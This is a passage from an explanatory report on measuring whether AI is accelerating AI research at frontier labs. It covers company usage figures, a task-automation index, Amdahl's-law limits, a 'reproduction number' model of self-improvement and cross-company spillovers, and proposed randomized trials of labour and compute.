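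### What AI companies report

AI companies can directly observe how AI affects the pace of their own research, but most of their published figures measure how much staff use AI rather than how much faster research advances. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

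Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright's *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (2026) provides a more systematic measure. They divided Anthropic's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI had automated it. The share of work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, and Tadepalli notes that it published only the totals. In September 2026, Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

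These two findings are compatible. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly.

A rising index also does not show that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that earlier technologies also had feedback loops, such as better chips running better chip-design tools. It lists experiment compute and the supply of training data among the limits that could slow software progress.

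Even a measured acceleration would be hard to interpret. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for improvements, similar to the one for an epidemic. It compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how much harder further progress gets. Hiring more people or buying more computers can speed up research without changing this number, so fast progress doesn't prove that it is above 1.

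The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices. If it is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next system, Burtsev's model implies that the extra progress grows by at most 20 per cent every six months, however much research a company does. At that rate, it would take about two years to double.

Figures from a single company can also mislead because they leave out improvements that spread between companies. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and improvements that spread from the other add 0.4. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Burtsev's model is illustrative, and no one has yet measured its inputs.

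### What past research can show about a new kind of researcher

Historical averages are a better guide to how quickly software improvements get harder to find than to how AI researchers would work. That difficulty depends partly on the software itself, and AI researchers would start from the same software. But they could differ greatly from human researchers in how they divide work, learn from experiments and benefit from greater intelligence. The historical estimates all come from people whose abilities changed little while their numbers and computers grew, so the estimates contain almost no information about what happens when the researchers themselves become more capable.

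The difficulty of the problem may itself depend on who is searching. Chess programs with different evaluation functions had returns to search that diminished at different rates, and a better AI researcher might likewise find directions that people overlooked. Past growth neither rules out such a change in difficulty nor provides evidence that one will occur. The central estimates for AI software are close enough to 1 that modest errors in either growth rate could reverse the answer, which is a reason to doubt confident answers in either direction.

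Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies measure the missing quantities directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute for experiments. If doubling the labour alone produced nearly as much extra progress as doubling both, compute would not be much of a bottleneck. If it produced almost no extra progress, the pessimistic estimate from Whitfill and Wu would be closer to the truth. Such trials are expensive with human teams, so they suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. A cheaper but weaker option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would expect from twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

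Another trial would measure how much researchers gain from more capable models. A company could randomly assign its staff an older or a newer model and compare how much research each group completed. It could then divide the difference by the gap between the models on the capabilities index and compare the result with the 15 per cent threshold. The company would still have to work out how much of its total research effort depends on staff productivity.

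Researchers could reduce the uncertainty about efficiency by testing the same algorithmic improvements at several scales of training. Companies could also publish how much compute they have used to train their models since 2024, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research, the input that would grow most in a software intelligence explosion.
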